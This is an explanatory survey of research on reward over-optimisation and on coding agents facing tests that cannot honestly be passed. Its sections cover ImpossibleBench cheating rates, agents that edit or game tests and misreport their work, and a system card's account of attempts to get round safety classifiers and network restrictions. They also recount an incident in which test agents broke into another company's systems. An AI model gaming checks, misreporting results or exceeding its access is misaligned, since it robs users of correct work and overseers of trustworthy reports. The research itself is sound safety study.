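If the largest errors are hard to reach, a less capable system may be safer because it can't reach them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this argument precise for an agent that judges outcomes by a fixed proxy. In one example, an agent running software for an electricity grid is rewarded partly for reducing the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them.

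They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that moves at random will probably fall over and do little harm, but a superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, which would probably be disastrous. They define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between these two outcomes.

Their first theorem gives the minimum information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold. This minimum is D/p, where D measures how far the threshold lies above what an arbitrary goal would achieve, and p is the highest chance that the agent could bring about any one outcome. If the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal achieves about 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A human choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so collecting them would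 take at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

This depends on the strong assumptions that the agent knows exactly how its environment works and maximises the proxy perfectly. It also assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. Real reward models do generalise from one outcome to others. The paper has a second theorem for outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argues that the required information would still be enormous. It leaves more realistic kinds of generalisation for later work.

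The result about limited capability, which the researchers call "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. They add a penalty that keeps the agent close to uninformed behaviour. However little information people provide, some combination of proxy and penalty strength lets the agent do better than it could with no information. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others.

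This fits the early, rising part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. But it proves only that a suitable proxy and a suitable limit exist. It doesn't show that a particular company's reward model is suitable, or how tight the limit should be.

### Stopping early, staying close and choosing at random

Lowering the standard helps with language models because it limits optimisation that would otherwise go on for too long. This differs from drop-out, where a less strict limit may lead a polluting firm that has given up to start cleaning again.

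The simplest limit is to stop training near the peak. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance at what point optimisation will turn harmful. That may be too pessimistic for a familiar set-up, where the fitted curves did predict later results, but it is a fair warning about new ones. Developers can also use a second judge to watch for the peak. In Yang and colleagues' study, the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the cheap one, so it was too expensive to use at every training step but affordable for regular checks.

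The researchers in that study also tested a partial remedy for training too long, Rubric Dropout, which hides a random selection of the criteria at each step so that the model can't rely on any one of them. Late in training, the largest model averaged 50.4 per cent on the science questions with ordinary training and 57.4 per cent with half the criteria hidden. Hiding criteria therefore reduced the loss in performance, but stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a higher score, 67.5 per cent.

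*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers a rule for how far to train a model on a reward score. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. In the paper's theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of ln M or of K, whichever is smaller, so K should grow only with the logarithm of M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by about 41 per cent.

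Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, closely matched the predicted effect of M. But the exact budget also depends on how well comparisons about one question carry over to another, which is hard to measure. They tested ways of selecting among a fixed model's answers, but have not yet tested the rule with human judges or by training the model itself.

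Engineers often enforce such a budget by subtracting a penalty from the reward as the language model drifts from its starting point. In the OpenAI experiment, this worked no better than stopping training early. For a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The researchers warn that other training settings might give a different result.

A small average drift can also hide a large change in rare behaviour. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's actions would be disastrous, and the reward model mistakenly gives these the highest scores. Raising their probability to 20 per cent requires a KL divergence of only about 1.34.

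In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a limit that addresses this. A "quantilizer" ranks the actions that the starting model might take and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction, such as the top 1 per cent. Each action in that group becomes 100 times as likely as before, which is the largest increase any action can get. The chance of disaster in the example is therefore at most 1 per cent. At a KL divergence of 1.34, a quantilizer would choose from the top 26 per cent, and the chance of disaster would be at most 0.04 per cent.

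Best-of-n sampling gives similar protection when n is small. The chance of picking a disastrous answer is about 1 per cent with 100 answers, 63 per cent with 10,000, and almost 100 per cent with 60,000.

A quantilizer is only as safe as the model it starts from, and small risks add up. An agent that takes 100 separate actions, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one. A quantilizer also gives up most of the benefit of a very capable system, since it is very unlikely to choose an excellent idea that the starting model would produce once in a million attempts.

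Choosing the fraction is also difficult. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's heavy-tailed cases, a proxy that has a 0.9 correlation with the target can become counterproductive when selection is stricter than about the top half. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. In another case, where the target also has a heavy tail, selection became counterproductive only at about the top one in four million.

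Developers can also collect new human comparisons and train a new reward model before the language model has exploited the old one too far. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd ln k to the final gold score, assuming each new reward model is as good as the first. With β at 0.5 and d at 2.7, going from one round to two would add about 0.94, and it would take two more rounds to add the same amount again. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but that each further round helps less.

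## Coding agents given tests that cannot honestly be passed

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, write programs and run them. Programmers usually check its programs with unit tests, which run a program on a chosen input and compare its output with the expected one. Unlike a reward model's score, which can always go higher, a set of unit tests has a maximum score, and good programmers often reach it. But if one of the tests is wrong, a correct program fails it, so nobody can honestly meet the usual demand to pass every test.

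### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately creates such tests by altering tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from large open-source projects. Each task has a written specification and a set of tests. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, so that a test requiring f(2) to equal 4 might now require 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so that f(2) must equal both 4 and 5.

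The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a flawed test. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking the instructions, so the researchers called the share of tasks it passed its "cheating rate", which would ideally be zero. The table shows the results for GPT-5, the strongest model they tested.

| Source of the tasks | One expected answer changed | Contradictory test added |
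|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (349 of each kind) | 76% | 54% |
| LiveCodeBench (103 of each kind) | 2.9% | 1% |

The rate of 2.9 per cent amounts to just three tasks. The much higher rates on SWE-bench may be partly due to the setting, where the agents worked with many files and a full set of tools. Zhong and colleagues found that agents with more elaborate tools generally cheated more.

An agent that passes a one-off test may have taken the test as the better guide to what the customer wants. That explanation is less plausible for the conflicting version, where no ordinary program could satisfy both tests. GPT-5 still passed more than half of the conflicting tasks from SWE-bench.

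Some of the altered tests had unintended faults. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later paper that reuses the benchmark, left out 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks and 54 of 348 one-off tasks because the altered files were broken, and some would not compile. GPT-5's cheating rate on the remaining conflicting tasks was still high, at about 67 per cent if it passed none of the broken ones and about 43 per cent if it passed all of them.

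Agents cheated more on the altered versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. All the altered tasks were equally impossible to pass honestly, but the easy ones may have been easier to cheat on. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut takes longer to find when the task involves a lot of unfamiliar code.

### Wording and repeated attempts

On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, changing the prompt's wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. The strictest prompt, which the researchers used for their main results, told agents to evaluate the tests critically, stop at any flawed one and explain the fault. It cut the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The wording did not significantly affect how many of the unaltered tasks the agents solved.

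The loosest prompt told agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests. No agent could do both, so it is debatable whether one that passed the tests was cheating. However, when another prompt left out the instruction to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85 per cent of the tasks.

Wording mattered much less on SWE-bench. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 54 to 66 per cent, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 50 to 55 per cent, so a prompt that curbs cheating on short puzzles may not be enough in a large project.

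Agents also cheated more when they could submit several times and see which tests had failed. Their average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33 to 38 per cent. The extra attempts helped with honest work too, raising the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common faulty tests are. Suppose that 5 in every 100 real tasks have one. On these averages, extra attempts would add nearly three honest passes per 100 tasks and only a quarter of a cheat. Faulty tests would have to affect more than 37.5 per cent of tasks before the extra cheats outnumbered the extra honest passes. (A program that is secretly wrong may do more harm than a correct one does good, which would make the trade less attractive.)

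### Newer models

Developers publish a "system card" with most new models, describing the models' abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, is hard to use for updating the ImpossibleBench figures because its summary gives no cheating rate for impossible tasks and none of its section headings mentions such tasks.

The summary does describe misconduct during Anthropic's internal use of the model. Monitoring caught occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and a few attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. All were aimed at finishing the user's task. This rate is not comparable with GPT-5's 54 per cent, because the misconduct was of a different kind and most everyday work can presumably be done honestly.

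In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, independent researchers Ozer and Nti (2026) tested more recent models on 20 small programming tasks they wrote. Each task had five tests, four that agreed with the specification and one that contradicted it. Each model attempted every task six times under different conditions, for 120 attempts per model. Two language models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol (itself one of the models tested), then judged whether agents that cheated had clearly explained the conflict in their reports to the user.

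| Model | Cheated | Explained the conflict clearly, among attempts with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

The instructions told agents to follow the specification, but also told them that passing all the tests was the condition for acceptance. This is close to the loosest ImpossibleBench prompt, under which GPT-5 cheated at a similar rate. So the comparison shows no sign that OpenAI's models have improved, but the tasks are too different to rule out improvement.

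The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts. That looks like a real improvement on Claude Opus 4.1, although a contradiction is much easier to deal with in a function of a few lines than in a large project. (Ozer and Nti used Claude to help write their data-collection code, and released the transcripts so that others could check the results.)

The same models also answered questions about what they would do. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose an improper shortcut in 200 written dilemmas but then cheated on most of the coding tasks, so a model's stated standards are poor evidence of how it will act.

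### Permission to stop

The main ImpossibleBench experiment told agents to stop if they found a flawed test but gave them no way to end the task. After a failed submission, they got the test results and another turn. Zhong and colleagues then ran a version that let agents flag a task error for a human, which ended the task immediately. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed little.

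Agents still could not pass the tests honestly, but they were now allowed to finish by admitting failure. This option slightly reduced performance on the original tasks, presumably because agents sometimes flagged tasks they could have solved.

Ozer and Nti got an even larger effect by telling agents that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. But the researchers added this condition after seeing the earlier results, and 80 of the attempts were by the two Claude models that had never cheated before. Because the new wording both set the priority and allowed agents to report the conflict instead of passing the test, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two instructions.

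Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, did partly separate them. The experiment used nine hard LiveCodeBench problems with accidental faults, such as a checker that rejected valid answers. Some agents could report a fault to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, some had both, and some had neither. The table gives the average for eight models.

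| Condition | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting channel only | 15.0% |
| Written policy only | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The policy reduced cheating more than the reporting channel did, so part of the benefit of these remedies probably comes from stating clearly what counts as cheating. With both, six of the eight models stopped cheating completely, and the share of problems the agents solved correctly did not fall. But Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more with either remedy alone than with neither. Gomez also included only models that had cheated at least 8 per cent of the time in a first trial. Nine problems are too few to tell how well the result would apply to other problems.

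The lack of an exit may have contributed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gomez reports that some of the tasks were impossible as set up. The 22 per cent of tasks that no model had previously solved took up 93 per cent of the agents' discussion on a channel they had improvised. OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four patterns that contributed to the incident.

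### Steering with "desperate" and "calm"

A language model represents each word it processes by long lists of numbers, called activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. To find the pattern for "desperate", they averaged the activations over the stories about desperation and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They could then "steer" the model by adding some of this pattern to its activations while it worked.

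Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that steering with the "desperate" pattern increased cheating on coding tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet, while steering with the "calm" pattern reduced it.

In one task, Claude had to write a program that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Without steering, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failure, spiked when Claude considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. This task is closer to an ideal standard than most in ImpossibleBench because its tests required the right behavior but were too strict about speed.

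The experiment does not show that Claude feels desperate, and Sofroniew and colleagues say their results do not imply any subjective experience. A model that has learned to predict human writing needs some representation of how desperate people behave, and the same representation can affect what it writes as an assistant. These representations mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, which may be a story character's. The researchers found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model's activations. The tone of the writing also doesn't reliably show whether the "desperate" representation is active, since steering with it sometimes led to cheating after reasoning that read as calm and methodical.

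Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Breaking Bad*, on three models whose activations anyone can inspect. They looked for a pattern that distinguished stories about tasks going badly from stories about tasks going well, rather than a pattern for an emotion. They told the models to avoid emotional words, and none of the stories involved cheating.

On one ImpossibleBench task, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B cheated 97 per cent of the time. Subtracting the "going badly" pattern, at a quarter of the activations' usual size, cut the rate to 39 per cent. Subtracting a "desperate" pattern cut it to 64 per cent, and subtracting a random one made no difference. On a second task, where the model cheated 41 per cent of the time, adding the "going badly" pattern raised the rate to 87 per cent.

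Doubling the amount subtracted eliminated cheating on the first task, but for a bad reason. In 13 of 20 attempts, the model repeatedly reported that the test had passed when it had just failed. A developer who looked only at the cheating rate would have mistaken this for success.

The changes to the pattern that affected cheating were about ten times as large as its ordinary rise before Qwen cheated, so the pattern probably explains only part of ordinary cheating. In most runs without cheating, the pattern at some point reached the level at which Qwen began cheating in other runs. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was about as strong in honest failures as in runs with cheating, although subtracting it still reduced cheating.

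### Giving up or gaming

Passing an impossible test is gaming, and it also means giving up on the specification, because the agent can't satisfy both the specification and the tests. If the agent flags the task instead, it gives up on the tests but still does what the user wants. Giving up on the tests would count as drop-out, but it is the right choice here, whereas a polluting firm that gives up on a limit does harm.

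A coding agent that can't pass the tests honestly has to choose between cheating and admitting failure, much as the hospital managers chose between faking their figures and paying the fine. The agent's training has probably rewarded passing tests far more often than admitting failure, which would explain why permission to stop can have such a large effect.

Cheating often seems to follow a failed honest attempt. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues added the "going badly" pattern, Qwen identified the contradiction just as often but abandoned honest fixes sooner. When they subtracted a moderate amount of the pattern, the runs without cheating kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the submission limit. This was better than cheating but wasteful, because Qwen had identified the contradiction and could have reported it and stopped.

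Ozer and Nti found a similar pattern among the three models that cheated in their main experiment. Repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68 to 86 per cent, while a threat of shutdown left it almost unchanged at 67. They made this comparison after seeing the data. Their planned test, which combined both kinds of pressure, was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

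The agents break a rule in order to reach the goal, so this is not quite the what-the-hell effect, in which people break a rule because they have stopped caring about the goal. Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the cheating either, since in 97 per cent of the attempts that involved it, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted.

However, the agents varied greatly in what they told users. Kimi K3 usually explained the conflict and asked for someone to correct the test. It still broke the instructions, but a user who reads the report can undo the damage. Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained the conflict clearly, and in about half of its attempts it implied that the program followed the specification.

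### Whether a reachable bar would help

To find out whether agents cheat less when the tests can be passed honestly, researchers would need to give them the same tasks with sound tests and the same opportunities to cheat. They would also have to look for cheating directly, because ImpossibleBench counts every pass as cheating, and a pass on a sound test may be honest.

Gomez counted acts of cheating instead of passes and found a rate close to zero on nine hard problems with sound tests. This suggests that faulty tests, more than difficulty, led the agents to cheat. But these were different problems from the nine faulty ones, and an agent has little to gain by cheating on a problem it can solve honestly.

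Tasks that an agent may or may not be able to solve are more informative than impossible ones. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave agents programming problems that had honest solutions, along with a forbidden source of answers. Google's Gemma-4-31B solved the problems honestly in early trials and never used the forbidden source, while GPT-OSS-20B used it in 18.7 per cent of attempts. A problem that one agent can solve may be too hard for another, so a developer can't remove the incentive to cheat just by checking that an honest solution exists.

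Some agents also cheat when they don't need to. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and agents avoided them in only 42.9 per cent of runs. Zhong and colleagues read some suspicious transcripts from the original, solvable tasks and found that most involved cheating.

Giving agents tests they can honestly pass probably prevents a good deal of cheating by removing the need for it. There is much less evidence that this would make an agent more honest when it next faced an impossible task. It might if the tests could be passed honestly during training. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues worry that training on impossible tasks could strengthen the tendency to cheat, because a cheat that passes the tests earns a reward.

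Lowering the required score without repairing the tests can also let incorrect programs through. In Ozer and Nti's tasks, a correct program passes four of the five tests. A company that requires all five therefore accepts only programs that violate the specification. If it requires any four, it accepts correct programs, but also programs that pass the faulty test and fail one of the sound ones. If the agent can flag the faulty test, the company can keep requiring programs to pass the other four.
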